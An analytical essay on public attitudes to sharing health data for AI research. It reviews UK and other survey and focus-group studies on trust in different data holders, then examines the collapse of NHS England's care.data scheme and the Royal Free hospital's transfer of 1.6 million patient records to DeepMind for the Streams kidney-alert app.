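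For *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026) ran eight online focus groups between May and July 2024, in which 41 adults in the UK discussed three scenarios. In the first, a university-led cancer project needed a limited set of health data. In the second, a patient decided, during a GP consultation about mental health, whether to give much broader data to a research database. In the third, a parent decided for a child, and the data would go abroad and a company would be involved.

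Participants were most comfortable with the university's project and most cautious about the child's data. The scenarios also differed in purpose, amount of data and whose data it was, so this order can't show how much of the caution was about the company. The reasons participants gave are more useful, though the group was not typical, since 30 of them had a chronic condition and 25 had a degree.

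### A guess about future uses

A patient who shares a blood test can't see what happens to it afterwards. One focus group participant accepted that the data might be anonymous now, but wondered what technology could do "in 10 years' time". Another thought people might start with good intentions and then find they could make money by selling the data on. If nobody can check future uses, the character of the organisation holding the data is one of the few things that can help people predict them.

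Kühnel and Wilke argue that most people cannot assess the risks and benefits of sharing health data, so they rely on trust. In their German survey, personal characteristics, health and digital skills together explained about 7% of the variation in willingness to share with research institutions. Adding trust in parliament, science and technology companies raised this to 32%. Each step up the five-point scale of trust in science went with a rise of 0.44 in willingness. (They put the difference between the least and most trusting people at more than two points, but four steps of 0.44 come to about 1.8.) In Hirst and colleagues' British survey, people with greater trust had more than twice the odds of being more willing to share, whether with government, companies or universities. Perceived risk made no difference. Both surveys show only that trust and willingness go together, possibly because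 some people are more trusting in general.

A common model, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), divides judgements of trustworthiness into three parts. Ability is whether an organisation is good at what it does, benevolence is whether it means well, and integrity is whether it behaves responsibly and does not take advantage. For the blood test, ability would include keeping hackers out, benevolence would include wanting patients to get better, and integrity would include keeping to the agreed use even if another became more profitable.

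*Trust and Perceived Trustworthiness in Health-Related Data Sharing Among UK Adults* (Goodman, Costa and Milne, 2025) drew on this model in a survey of 1,192 people in July 2022. About 76% said the NHS could usually or almost always be trusted with their health data, and 45% said the same of health technology companies. More than half of that gap came from people who couldn't choose an answer (14% for the NHS and 32% for the companies), and the rest came from people who distrusted the companies. Many people evidently don't know what to expect from a technology company, which fits the idea that they are trying to predict its behaviour.

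Goodman and colleagues also asked which reasons for trust mattered most. The top reason for trusting the NHS was "They behave responsibly". For technology companies, the top reasons were responsible behaviour and being open about what they do. Familiarity was the top reason only for family. These answers suggest that integrity matters more than ability or benevolence, although the questions were new and unvalidated. Kuo and colleagues' participants also treated these three parts of trust separately. They generally trusted clinicians more than researchers or company representatives to ask for consent, but many doubted that a doctor would understand AI well enough to explain its risks.

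If people use the holder to predict what will happen to their data, they should care less about who it is once they have better evidence. The focus groups wanted such evidence, including a narrow purpose, named users, the minimum necessary data and a date for deletion. The holder matters less in most of the experiments that state a purpose and safeguards than in polls that leave them out. But a promise is evidence only if people believe it, so a company that people expect to break its promises will gain little by making them.

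### Profit from data given freely

Some people take a company's profit motive as a warning about how it will behave later. One of Kuo and colleagues' participants suspected that a company offering to build AI for the public good really wanted to collect data for its other businesses. Others think it unfair that patients give their data for nothing and somebody else gets rich from it. They could refuse even if they were certain that the company would keep every promise.

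Few people seem to reject all profit, however. Kuo and colleagues' participants were suspicious of companies, and one said that "illness is money for them", but they generally accepted commercial research if patients benefited. Another was content for a university to make money from start-ups because the money would pay for education. In their review, Baines and colleagues also found that people could accept profit if the public clearly benefited, if that benefit came before commercial gain, and if the company shared the profits or reinvested them for the public good. Some groups are stricter. *British South Asian ancestry participants views of pharmacogenomics clinical implementation and research*, a study of attitudes to genetic tests that guide prescribing, reports that participants favoured sharing data if researchers had no financial stake and the benefits would be shared.

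It is less clear what people mean by sharing the benefit. *Public responses to the sharing and linkage of health data* (Aitken, de St Jorre and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 qualitative studies. Participants in six of them wanted assurances that public benefit would come before profit, but participants in only one asked for the profits to be shared or reinvested. Participants in three thought it right for companies to pay for public data. Money may not have come up in some of the other studies, so these counts are only a rough guide.

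*Sharing Government Health Data With the Private Sector* (2021), by Braunack-Mayer, Fabrianesi and colleagues, reports an Australian online survey of 2,537 people from May and June 2019. The questions were about the government giving de-identified health data to private companies, such as drug companies and makers of medical devices. Between 52% and 58% were willing to share, depending on the purpose. Participants then had to suppose that the government had already decided to share the data, and rate the importance of various conditions on a seven-point scale. At least 80% rated each condition as important, except the condition that the company should pay, which 61% thought important.

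Braunack-Mayer and colleagues published fuller figures for the people who wanted companies to ask for consent first (just over half of the sample) and for those who preferred an opt-out:

| Condition | Important to those preferring opt-in | Important to those preferring opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| The company stores the data safely | 94.8% | 88.7% |
| Strict rules stop it passing the data on | 94.0% | 88.1% |
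| The research is likely to benefit society | 91.9% | 86.3% |
| People know how it will use the data | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| People know which company has the data | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| An independent ethics committee approves | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| The company publishes all results, good and bad | 87.0% | 81.9% |
| The company pays for the data | 62.5% | 59.7% |

More than half of the whole sample thought companies should not be allowed to profit from the data, and a quarter disagreed. Yet a fee paid to the government came last among the conditions in both groups. It evidently doesn't resolve the objection to profit, perhaps because patients would receive none of the money or because it makes the arrangement look like a sale. The survey did not include a condition that profits go back into healthcare, which might have scored better.

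People who rate conditions one at a time don't have to choose between them, so they can call nearly all of them important. The conditions may still have been real terms of agreement rather than a polite way of refusing, because people who were willing to share rated most of them as more important than the others did. This evidence is weak, though, since people who choose high numbers for everything would produce the same pattern.

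If people withhold consent because of profit, then guaranteeing public benefit and reinvesting earnings should raise consent, and more people should consent to a non-profit developer than to a company with the same purpose and safeguards. The discomfort among participants in NHS England's deliberations when a non-profit body wanted to develop a drug or device suggests that the prospect of profit matters whatever the type of organisation.

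### Someone to hold to account

People can also think two organisations are equally risky but prefer the one they could hold responsible. Kuo and colleagues' participants agreed that all data systems are vulnerable. "If you put data in, it will be hacked," one said. So they asked what would happen after a hack, including who would deal with complaints and what the consequences would be. One participant thought that doctors should not be responsible for consent and wanted "somebody who's going to put their head on the block".

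*Moving from trust to trustworthiness* (Aitken, Cunningham-Burley and Pagliari, 2016) reports on focus groups about the Scottish Health Informatics Programme, or SHIP. One participant asked, "I wonder who the captain of this ship is really then?" Another said the main thing was who controlled the data and who was responsible for it. The review by Aitken, de St Jorre and colleagues attributes the public sector's advantage over the private sector largely to people's greater confidence in how it handles accountability and data protection, but bases this on only three of its 25 studies.

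In *Data for sale*, the philosopher Mackenzie Graham (2021) argues that accountability should replace trust in companies altogether. Graham distinguishes three attitudes. Reliance is acting as if something will happen, as when a commuter relies on a bus. Trust adds a belief about the other party's motives or commitments. Confidence rests on rules that make an outcome predictable. A client can have confidence in a lawyer who cares only about money, because the lawyer needs a licence to practise and the client can seek formal sanctions.

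In Graham's view, sharing health data with companies should work the same way. Companies' commitments to shareholders may conflict with patients' interests, and outsiders can rarely verify companies' motives. Patients also care mainly about the outcome, so motives matter less than they would in a friendship. The law can fine a company for misusing data but cannot make it benevolent. If Graham's argument matches what people want, independent audits, large fines and a right to sue should raise consent more than statements about a company's values.

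The Australian results do not fit this prediction well. About 60% of participants thought that the government could not stop companies from misusing the data, even if it tried, and this belief was as common among people willing to share their data as among those who were not. The willing participants were, however, more likely to trust companies and to accept their making a profit. If accountability were the main concern, people who doubted the government's power should have been less willing to share. But this is only a correlation, and many participants may have answered quickly without connecting the questions.

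To have confidence in rules, people must also trust whoever enforces them. Several Australians cited the government's problems with the national census as a reason to doubt the government, although no survey question covered how well it looked after data. A strict regulator would reassure them only if they thought it competent and independent.

### The setting in which people gave the data

On Nissenbaum's theory, a recipient can be unacceptable even if it is trustworthy. Patients tell doctors things on the understanding that the information will serve their care, and that expectation still applies after the data moves. *Patient Perspectives and Preferences for Consent in the Digital Health Context* (Kassam, Ilkina and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes trust as depending on how closely a service matches people's expectations. Kuo and colleagues' participants generally trusted healthcare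 providers but worried about data leaving clinical systems. *Data-driven research and healthcare* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2023) likewise notes that public trust in the NHS does not seem to extend to its sharing of data with private companies.

These observations fit the theory, but they would also fit a simple dislike of companies. Better evidence comes from cases where a trusted organisation is the outsider. The Health Foundation's survey found wide trust in the NHS with health data but not with information about shopping. *Understanding the Barriers and Facilitators to Sharing Patient-Generated Health Data*, a review of research on people with long-term conditions, reports that patients become distrustful when asked for information that seems highly personal and irrelevant to the context. *Stakeholders’ perceptions of personal health data sharing*, another review, includes an American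 study in which people seemed more resistant to sharing health data with scientific studies than with the companies that sold them their devices and apps. The theory would predict this reversal of the usual ranking, since the seller already belongs to the setting, but the finding was the researchers' impression and not a measurement.

The setting can't be the whole explanation. Hirst and colleagues found that people preferred a university to a private organisation as a recipient of their customer records, even though a university is an outsider to shops and social networks.

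If the setting matters, changing how data flows should help a company more than its good record does. The company could ask people specifically about the new use, or work under the health service's supervision so that patients see it as part of their care. Removing identifying details may also change what people expect. In a study by Riordan and colleagues that Kassam and colleagues review, 91% of 3,157 people expected to be asked for consent before anyone used records that identified them, compared with 49% for de-identified records.

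### Past treatment

Some people judge a new holder by how earlier ones treated them. A participant with bipolar disorder in Kuo and colleagues' focus groups said of the diagnosis, "It's been used against me," and was very worried about companies using such information. The NHS England exercises found similar distrust, including of the health service, among people whom public institutions had treated badly.

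*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* reports a larger American survey of 2,039 people, in which 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. The odds of trusting it were about a third lower among people who had experienced discrimination while seeking care, after allowing for other differences. Health literacy and knowledge of AI made no detectable difference to trust, so explaining the technology better might not help much. The survey can't show whether discrimination or distrust came first, and people who already distrust a health system may be more likely to see their treatment as discriminatory.

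*What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*, a British study of AI in diabetic eye screening, found that concerns about trust, data security and accountability for errors were most common among Black and Asian patients and staff. Baines and colleagues found that Black participants were often less willing than white ones to share health data, though not in every study. Neither finding shows that the cause was how these groups were treated in the past.

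Good experiences can also carry over. In a study of people with HIV in the same review of long-term conditions, patients who trusted their care team, or felt that it spent enough time with them, were more willing to share information with both clinical and non-clinical staff at their clinic. If this explanation is right, a public body can't reassure people who have suffered discrimination by pointing out that it is public. It would have to treat them better over a long period, and until then their preference for public over private holders should be weaker than other people's.

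### Is judging by the holder a bias?

Trust is an attitude people have towards an organisation, while trustworthiness is a quality of the organisation, and either can exist without the other. In one of Graham's examples, employees trust a company because they think it cares about their safety, but it disciplines staff for sexual harassment only to avoid bad publicity. Conversely, Goodman and colleagues point out that being trustworthy is of little use if people can't tell which organisations are trustworthy. Polls measure trust, so they give little evidence of whether an organisation deserves it.

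When people know little else, it is sensible to judge by who holds the data. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 20% chance that a technology company would use her data in a way she objects to, and a 5% chance that a hospital would. (The numbers are invented.) She has good reason to prefer the hospital. If she also believes that an auditor would stop nine in ten such uses at either organisation, the chances fall to 2% and 0.5%, and the difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 1.5. If she thinks the auditor would stop only one in ten, the difference is still 13.5 points. Her preference for the hospital is reasonable in each case, but its strength should depend on how well she thinks the safeguards work.

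Many people do seem to adjust their preferences as they learn about safeguards. Participants in deliberations, for example, often became more accepting of companies as they learned how the NHS controls access to its data. A preference based on a forecast of risk would look more like a bias if it stayed equally strong whatever people learned about the safeguards. But an objection to profit, or to taking data out of its original setting, may be a view about what is right rather than a misjudgment of risk.

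People sometimes judge data holders by things that have little to do with data. For instance, confidence in utility companies' data practices fell during the argument over energy prices and sewage. Trusting the NHS with data because its nurses are kind would be a similar mistake, since their kindness has little bearing on database security. A public body can also be less careful with records than a company. None of these surveys compared people's trust with how often each kind of holder has misused or lost data, so they don't establish whether the public's ranking is accurate on average.

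## Why did care.data fail although the NHS held the records?

NHS England paused care.data within weeks of writing to the public about it, more than a million people objected, and the government abandoned the scheme in July 2016. It failed even though British polls put the NHS and its doctors near the top of the organisations that people trust with health data. The NHS would also have been collecting its own patients' records, a public body would have stored them, and Parliament had already passed the law that allowed it.

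### What would have left the surgery

NHS England planned the scheme, and the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), a public body that had replaced the NHS Information Centre in April 2013, was to run it. Every month, software would copy data from GP practices' computers to HSCIC. Presser, Hruskova and colleagues report in *Care.data and access to UK health records* that each record would include the patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender, along with diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations, referrals and measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol. It would leave out handwritten notes and information on sensitive subjects such as HIV, abortion, fertility treatment and abuse. HSCIC would then use the identifiers to link each person's GP record to their hospital records, which the NHS had collected centrally since the 1980s.

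HSCIC could publish averages for large groups of patients. It would release individual records only to approved users, normally in pseudonymised form, with a code in place of the identifiers. Because the code stays the same, a user can follow one patient over several years, and someone with other data about that patient might work out who it is. Universities, hospital trusts, think tanks, drug companies and other private companies could apply and would pay a fee. An HSCIC advisory group would check an applicant's security, its stated purpose and whether it needed all the data it had asked for, though Presser and colleagues found the group's criteria unclear.

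The Health and Social Care Act 2012 made patient consent unnecessary. It allowed NHS England to direct HSCIC to collect the data, and section 259 allowed HSCIC to require GP practices to supply it. But practices were the controllers of the records, so they still had a duty under the Data Protection Act 1998 to tell patients about the new use. A practice would break the 2012 Act if it refused to supply the data, and might break the 1998 Act if it complied before its patients knew. NHS England did not promise to respect patients' objections until after a 2013 government review of how the health service handled information.

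When NHS England (2013) announced the scheme's technical specification in May, it said the data would go to "NHS organisations in anonymised form". Anybody who relied on this would have thought the data would never leave the NHS. The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners had helped to write the guidance and welcomed it. But the law allowed many more recipients, and pseudonymised data is not anonymous. Carter and colleagues list six official aims for the scheme, the last of which was to drive economic growth by attracting health research to England.

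### From launch to closure

According to medConfidential's *What actually happened with care.data?*, NHS England first planned to tell patients about care.data through posters in surgeries, but the Information Commissioner said that posters would not be enough. In August 2013, NHS England gave GPs eight weeks to inform their patients. The GPs protested that they lacked the time and money, and in October NHS England agreed to run its own £2 million publicity campaign.

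The main part of the campaign was a leaflet called "Better information means better care", sent out in January 2014. It explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, and mentioned care.data only when directing readers to a website. It had no opt-out form and told people who objected to speak to their GP. An official oversight panel advised that the leaflet was not fit for purpose, but by then it was already with the printers. The Royal Mail delivered it unaddressed, sometimes folded inside takeaway menus, and skipped households that had opted out of junk mail, who were probably among the people most concerned about privacy. In a BBC poll that February, 29% of 860 adults remembered receiving it.

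On 19 February 2014 NHS England postponed the first uploads from April to the autumn. In May the Care Act limited the release of data to purposes that served health and care, without distinguishing between public and private applicants. In October NHS England chose four areas, with 265 practices and 2 million patients, to test better ways of informing people. The tests were delayed repeatedly. In September 2015, two days after they were due to start, the government announced a review by Fiona Caldicott, whom it had appointed as the first National Data Guardian. She reported in July 2016, and the government closed the scheme the same month.

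A type 1 objection kept a patient's data in the GP practice, and a type 2 objection was meant to stop HSCIC from passing on data that identified the patient. (The national data opt-out later replaced type 2.) Digital Health's *Delay to 700,000 patient opt-outs* (2015) reports that HSCIC had not acted on 700,000 type 2 objections more than a year after patients registered them. HSCIC said it lacked the staff and systems to do so, and feared that acting on them might affect people's care. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, eventually directed HSCIC to uphold the objections from 29 April 2016, less than three months before the scheme closed.

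In April 2016, HSCIC (2016) reported that 2.2% of more than 56 million patients, or about 1.2 million people, had type 2 objections. HSCIC's *Care Information Choices, May 2016* (2016) counted 1,461,877 type 1 objections, but some patients appeared at more than one practice. HSCIC could not match the two lists, according to HSJ's *HSCIC publishes fresh data on people opting out of Care.data*, so the number of objectors could have been between about 1.2 million and 2.7 million. The 1.5 million figure that researchers often quote is probably just the type 1 count.

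Even the highest of these totals is under 5% of patients, so mass refusal did not stop the scheme. NHS England paused it while most patients still knew nothing about it.

### Where the hospital records had gone

People judged HSCIC partly by what its predecessor had done with hospital records. The predecessor had sold patient records covering 1997 to 2010 to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks. Vezyridis and Timmons, in *Understanding the care.data conundrum*, explain that the institute's researchers combined the records with credit ratings to advise insurers on pricing critical illness cover. The records did not name anybody, and nothing suggests that an insurer looked up a customer. But medConfidential says that news of the sale broke 48 hours after the public had heard that insurers would never use GP data and that GP data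 would be as safe as hospital data.

In March 2014 newspapers reported that the management consultancy PA Consulting had obtained the complete set of hospital records. In April HSCIC published a list of 160 organisations to which it had released data, 56 of them private.

HSCIC's board asked one of its non-executive directors, Nick Partridge, to review everything its predecessor had released between 2005 and 2013. Partridge (2014), in *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre*, counted 3,059 releases from which somebody might have identified a patient. Grouping the smaller categories gives this breakdown:

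| Recipient | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 879 | 28.7% |
| Department of Health and the NHS | 827 | 27.0% |
| Private companies | 588 | 19.2% |
| Public corporations, such as the Audit Commission | 358 | 11.7% |
| Research organisations, charities and professional bodies | 259 | 8.5% |
| Government departments, agencies and other public bodies | 122 | 4.0% |
| Named individuals | 24 | 0.8% |
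| Unknown | 2 | 0.1% |

Companies therefore received about a fifth of the releases. (Vezyridis and Timmons put the share at more than half in the auditors' sample, which is hard to reconcile with the full list.) Four of the agreements were with three reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, and HSCIC asked all three to delete the data. The number of releases is a poor measure of how much data each recipient had. One release could contain every hospital record in England, and the auditors counted each long-running research project once, even if it received monthly updates.

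PwC's *Data Release Review* (2014), the audit Partridge relied on, checked about a tenth of the releases. It could not confirm proper approval for any of the seven sampled releases that Northgate, a contractor, had handled before 2009. The clearest breaches, though, involved medical research, mostly at universities. Nine studies were receiving data on deaths without the legal clearance they needed, and HSCIC suspended their access. The review therefore provides no evidence that companies broke the rules more often than the universities that people prefer.

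Partridge and PwC described the same findings differently. PwC saw no "significant or systemic failings", while Partridge concluded that it was "not clear if data has been released for appropriate purposes in all cases". Both conclusions are defensible, because missing paperwork doesn't prove that anyone released data improperly. PwC also did not check whether recipients had used the data as agreed or destroyed it afterwards. Nobody had complained to the Information Centre about a release, but few patients knew about the releases. According to Digital Health, HSCIC explained the lapses by saying that "there was a clear goal to get data out". Partridge recommended regular audits of recipients, a public register of releases, and a way for outsiders to analyse data without taking a copy.

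### Lawful, but without a social licence

Carter and colleagues published their explanation in January 2015, while the scheme was on hold. They argue that NHS England assumed patients would extend to care.data the goodwill they show towards ordinary medical research, though the scheme lacked most of what earns that goodwill. They do not argue that NHS England broke the law. People usually join a study because they trust whoever recruits them, believe the work is worthwhile, and expect researchers to follow rules. They also expect that their help will benefit other patients and that nobody will exploit them. Most do not read the consent form closely, but being asked to sign it reassures them that the researchers are acting properly.

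On this account, care.data had three weaknesses. The leaflet and the uncertain opt-out gave people little reason to trust the scheme. Monthly extraction changed the GP's role from keeping confidences to passing them on, as the law required. The link with economic growth made it doubtful that the scheme served the public good. Carter and colleagues conclude that a social licence requires reciprocity, beginning with proper two-way communication, and an assurance that nobody will exploit patients. They say the scheme must also serve the public good, which can include creating wealth if somebody holds data users to account.

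Carter and colleagues' argument explains why researchers' warnings in 2006 misled policy-makers. That year the Academy of Medical Sciences complained that regulators were stricter than the public wanted, and urged the government to be bold. But the public support it cited was for medical research, and five of care.data's six aims were about running the health service. The argument is weak in that Carter and colleagues reason back from the scheme's failure. They did not survey patients, so they can't show which of the three faults did the most damage or whether the scheme would have survived without one of them.

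Vezyridis and Timmons apply Nissenbaum's contextual integrity to care.data. A patient tells a GP about a symptom in confidence, to get treatment. Under care.data, the law would have required the GP to pass that information to HSCIC, which would then have released it to an approved applicant under a contract. This would have changed both who received the information and on what terms. They think insurers were especially unwelcome because private insurance depends on refusing people who are ill or charging them more, which is the opposite of what the NHS is for. Drug companies at least give the health service something in return, though many people think they charge too much for it.

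Their best evidence is a comparison with other databases, such as QResearch, which already collected GP records for research without patients' explicit consent and provoked no comparable protest. Practices chose whether to join them, patients had one simple opt-out, and the databases were academic or run by public bodies. This suggests that people can accept the reuse of GP records when it stays close to medicine, but it doesn't prove it, because those databases never sent a leaflet to every home and many patients had probably never heard of them. Hospital records had been sold for years without protest, which shows how much the public's reaction depends on whether people know.

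### Rival explanations

Many people blame poor communication. Hays and Daker-White, in *The care.data consensus?*, collected 9,895 tweets about the scheme from 17 February to 7 March 2014 and, after removing retweets and spam, analysed 3,537 by 904 people. Supporters and opponents shared many of the same concerns, and almost all of them thought the publicity had been seriously flawed. Many critics did not oppose a national database in principle, and some wanted to choose which users could have their data. The tweets show what troubled people who were paying attention, including consent, the security of the data and its sale to companies. They don't show what the wider public thought, since five people wrote a fifth of them and more than 60% of people still had not heard of care.data in June.

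A better leaflet might have avoided the pause, but it would also have had to tell people that companies could apply for their records. Knowing more did not reassure GPs. In January 2014, 41% of 400 GPs in a survey said that they would opt out themselves, nearly twenty times the share of patients who had registered a type 2 objection by 2016. (More of the GPs may have said so than ever did it.)

The opt-out alone is a weaker explanation, because QResearch and similar databases also relied on one. Three-quarters of GPs wanted care.data to ask for consent, but a parliamentary inquiry reported that most of the public preferred an opt-out, which would keep the data representative. The inquiry mainly consulted research bodies and charities that favoured data sharing, so its finding needs some caution. The details of care.data's opt-out were more damaging, because patients could not let universities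 use their data while refusing companies. Under the original plan, they also could not withdraw data that HSCIC had already collected.

GPs' opposition mattered more, because the scheme could not work without them. Some of their local committees considered a boycott, and in July 2014 the BMA's annual meeting called for a halt to the scheme that its leaders had welcomed a year earlier. GP practices, rather than the NHS as a whole, held the records, and care.data would have moved copies to a new body that few patients could have named. The scheme might still have succeeded, since participants in NHS England's later deliberations wanted to take decisions about GP data away from practices. But those participants had time to consider the idea and wanted independent people to share in the decisions, while in 2013 most patients learned nothing until NHS England had settled the plan.

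The insurers' story probably did not cause the pause, although medConfidential says it did. Hays and Daker-White found that tweets about insurers came mostly in the batch they captured on 24 February, after NHS England had announced the delay. Newspapers had, however, been reporting since January that drug and insurance companies would be able to buy the data. The story more likely made the scheme hard to restart. NHS England had offered the safety of hospital records as a reason to trust it with GP records, and after February that argument counted against it.

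Interviews from 2016 support this reading. For *Resisting big data exploitations in public healthcare*, Vezyridis and Timmons interviewed nine citizens who had opted out or campaigned against care.data, seven GPs and 11 researchers. None rejected the use of health data for research in principle. The citizens wanted a say in who would use their data and who would benefit, and several feared that companies would use it to weaken the NHS. One said that the "fire storm around care.data was only partially about care.data", since people were also reacting to the discovery that the NHS had been selling hospital data. The sample is small and mostly well educated, and it excludes people who objected for less considered reasons or never objected at all.

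Poor communication and GPs' resistance probably forced care.data to pause, and revelations about who had received patient data earlier probably turned the pause into a failure. How much each of these mattered is a judgement, because no comparable scheme had only one of these problems.

### What closure cost

The scheme's supporters could fairly say that patients also lost something when it failed. About 90% of care takes place outside hospitals, and hospital records leave out prescriptions and test results, so they can't show whether a drug prescribed by a GP keeps people out of hospital. The NHS credits hospital data with helping to introduce targeted bowel cancer screening in 2006. One estimate, which Vezyridis and Timmons cite, put the possible savings from analysing electronic health records at between £16.5 billion and £66 billion a year, though such a wide range suggests that nobody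 knew the real figure.

The dispute also harmed research that had nothing to do with care.data. One researcher told Vezyridis and Timmons that some organisations had withdrawn from an existing database and that promoting it had become difficult. Another said that getting access took much longer, but thought it should always have been that strict. Objections can also make research less reliable if the people who object differ from those who don't. Excluding companies can also make it harder to bring medicines to market. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who criticised the scheme, told Presser and colleagues that people are happy for his university to have their data but not for the drug company Glaxo to have it, though the university would need such a company to bring a medicine to market.

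Nobody seems to have measured these losses. Researchers could still use GP records in existing databases, but they lost the chance of a complete, linked national collection. People still wanted such a collection after care.data closed, which led to the 2021 plan that set off another wave of opt-outs. Supporters can blame critics for some of the delay, but NHS England chose to launch the scheme before it could act on people's objections or tell them plainly who would receive their data.

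Patients' trust in the NHS did not extend to the organisations it might supply with data, and in law there was little reason why it should. Partridge noted that a recipient became the controller of the data as soon as it arrived, so patients then depended on an organisation they had not chosen and might never have heard of. The Information Centre could not show that recipients had deleted their copies when they should have. The NHS itself also lost some trust. One citizen interviewed by Vezyridis and Timmons, a data protection officer, no longer trusted the NHS with personal data and would probably have trusted a supermarket more, because a supermarket that lost its customers' data would lose money.

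## What went wrong between the Royal Free hospital and DeepMind?

In September 2015, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs the Royal Free, Barnet and Chase Farm hospitals, agreed to give identifiable patient records to DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014. The government ordered the review that ended care.data in the same month. DeepMind was building the trust a phone app called Streams, which would warn doctors about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The records covered about 1.6 million people, none of whom knew about the transfer.

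The documents do not show a technology company training AI on NHS records, though people often remember the case that way. The hospital, which patients trust, stayed legally in charge of the records while a much less trusted kind of organisation did the work. The case is therefore a good test of how much the company's identity explains.

### What the hospital sent

The trust signed its agreement with Google UK Limited rather than with DeepMind. The National Data Guardian's *Freedom of Information Request* (2017) dates the agreement 30 September 2015. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, DeepMind began processing the records on 18 November.

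*Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), a Court of Appeal judgment in a later claim by patients, describes the data the trust sent to DeepMind. The hospital's computers generated a message for each event in a patient's care, such as an admission, an X-ray order or a test result. Each message identified the patient, and some included notes typed by staff. The trust sent five years of these records, then a live feed of new ones. Its laboratories also tested blood for GP surgeries, so some of the 1.6 million patients may never have visited one of its hospitals.

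DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without saying how many records it had. The public found out in April from *New Scientist*. Mourby (2025), in *Private by default*, quotes the magazine's report that the data would include information about people who were HIV-positive and details of drug overdoses and abortions. Care.data would have excluded data on HIV and abortion.

### What Streams computed

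Streams checked blood tests for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Royal Free Hospital's *Request for information* (2016), a letter to the National Data Guardian, explains that Streams used an algorithm that NHS England required hospitals to adopt in 2014. The algorithm worked out a patient's usual creatinine level from the previous year's tests and looked for a worrying change. If it found one, Streams would send an alert to a doctor's phone and show the patient's older results and medical history.

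According to Royal Free London, a later audit by the law firm Linklaters found that Streams applied "a simple decision tree". People had written its rules in advance, so adding more patients' records did not change how it decided whom to flag. A machine-learning model would have derived its own rules from the records.

The Court of Appeal's summary of the evidence also indicates that DeepMind did not use patients' records to design the app. Between July and November 2015 its engineers worked with made-up data. They then used real records to test whether Streams showed the right information about the right patient. By July 2016 the hospital had run three rounds of tests, lasting 13 days in total.

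In October 2015, DeepMind and Google asked an NHS ethics committee to approve a project that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury and other kinds of deterioration. The committee approved it in November. The following July, Royal Free Hospital said the project was waiting for further approvals and no work had started. Google and DeepMind later told the court that they had not pursued it.

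No published evidence shows that any record trained a model. Much of the evidence that none did comes from the hospital and the companies. The trust also commissioned the audit, though at the request of the Information Commissioner, who had spent a year investigating. Even academic lawyers have had trouble describing the case. Taylor and Wilson (2020), in *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data*, corrected an article that had said the trust shared the records for "development and testing". The new version says the trust maintained that the records were for clinical safety testing.

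The popular memory is closer to what the contract allowed. Julia Powles, a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson, the journalist who had broken the story, examined the eight-page agreement in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017). Besides kidney alerts, it let the company build tools for diagnosis and "decision support" across a range of illnesses and organs, and it did not rule out AI. In January 2016 the trust and DeepMind also signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding that anticipated a much broader partnership. Powles and Hodson conclude from it that DeepMind most wanted data for machine-learning research.

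### Was testing an app direct care?

When doctors and nurses share a patient's record with colleagues for direct care, the NHS treats the patient as having given implied consent, so they don't ask permission each time. The Royal Free relied on this implied consent to send the records to DeepMind. Without it, the trust would have needed patients' explicit agreement or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which it did not seek.

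Critics first objected that most of the patients would never need the app. The trust had said that kidney injury affects more than one in six inpatients, so Powles and Hodson reasoned that as many as five in six patients were not receiving any care through Streams. The true share was probably higher, since the records also covered outpatients and people whose GP had sent a blood sample for testing.

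DeepMind replied that nobody can know in advance who will need an alert. A patient who comes in with a broken hip may develop kidney injury days later, and the doctor will then want the old results. Hospitals' record systems all store information about people who may never return, and DeepMind compared itself to the firms that host GPs' records. It also denied having a direct care relationship with anybody, arguing that this relationship is between the patient and the clinician, and that a contractor only handles data for the clinician.

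This defence is good for an app that doctors are using. It is weaker for the period in dispute, because Streams did not go into use until early 2017, more than a year after DeepMind received the records. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, objected on these grounds. She argued in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. She added that implied consent holds only where the sharing matches what patients reasonably expect, and she did not think this sharing did.

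Stephen Powis, the trust's medical director, replied that Caldicott had misunderstood and that the trust had used identifiable data only for testing, never for development (Powis, 2016). Caldicott accepted that hospitals must test software but did not change her conclusion. In a February 2017 letter, leaked to Sky News and quoted by The Independent, she wrote that the data had been transferred to test Streams and "not for the provision of direct care to patients".

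The number of records the tests used is still in dispute. A witness for Google said that testers used the data of 200 to 300 patients, and the High Court accepted this. The patients' lawyers argued that the tests had involved all 1.6 million, citing the Information Commissioner's description of them. The Court of Appeal did not need to settle the point. If Google's figure is right, the tests used about one in every 5,000 to 8,000 of the records DeepMind held.

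The Royal Free said doctors would need full patient histories once Streams was live, and that gaps in them could lead to avoidable harm. That explains why the finished app needed the records, but not why DeepMind needed all of them from the first day of testing.

### What the Information Commissioner decided

The campaign group medConfidential complained to both regulators in June 2016. On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) lists breaches of four of the Act's eight principles. The trust had not told patients about the processing and had no valid legal basis for it. It had not shown that it needed to supply 1.6 million records. Patients who did not know about the processing could not use their right to object. The contract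 did too little to ensure that DeepMind processed only minimal data for limited purposes. Denham was also concerned that the trust had not assessed the privacy risks before the project began. Its assessment started on 8 October 2015, after the parties had signed.

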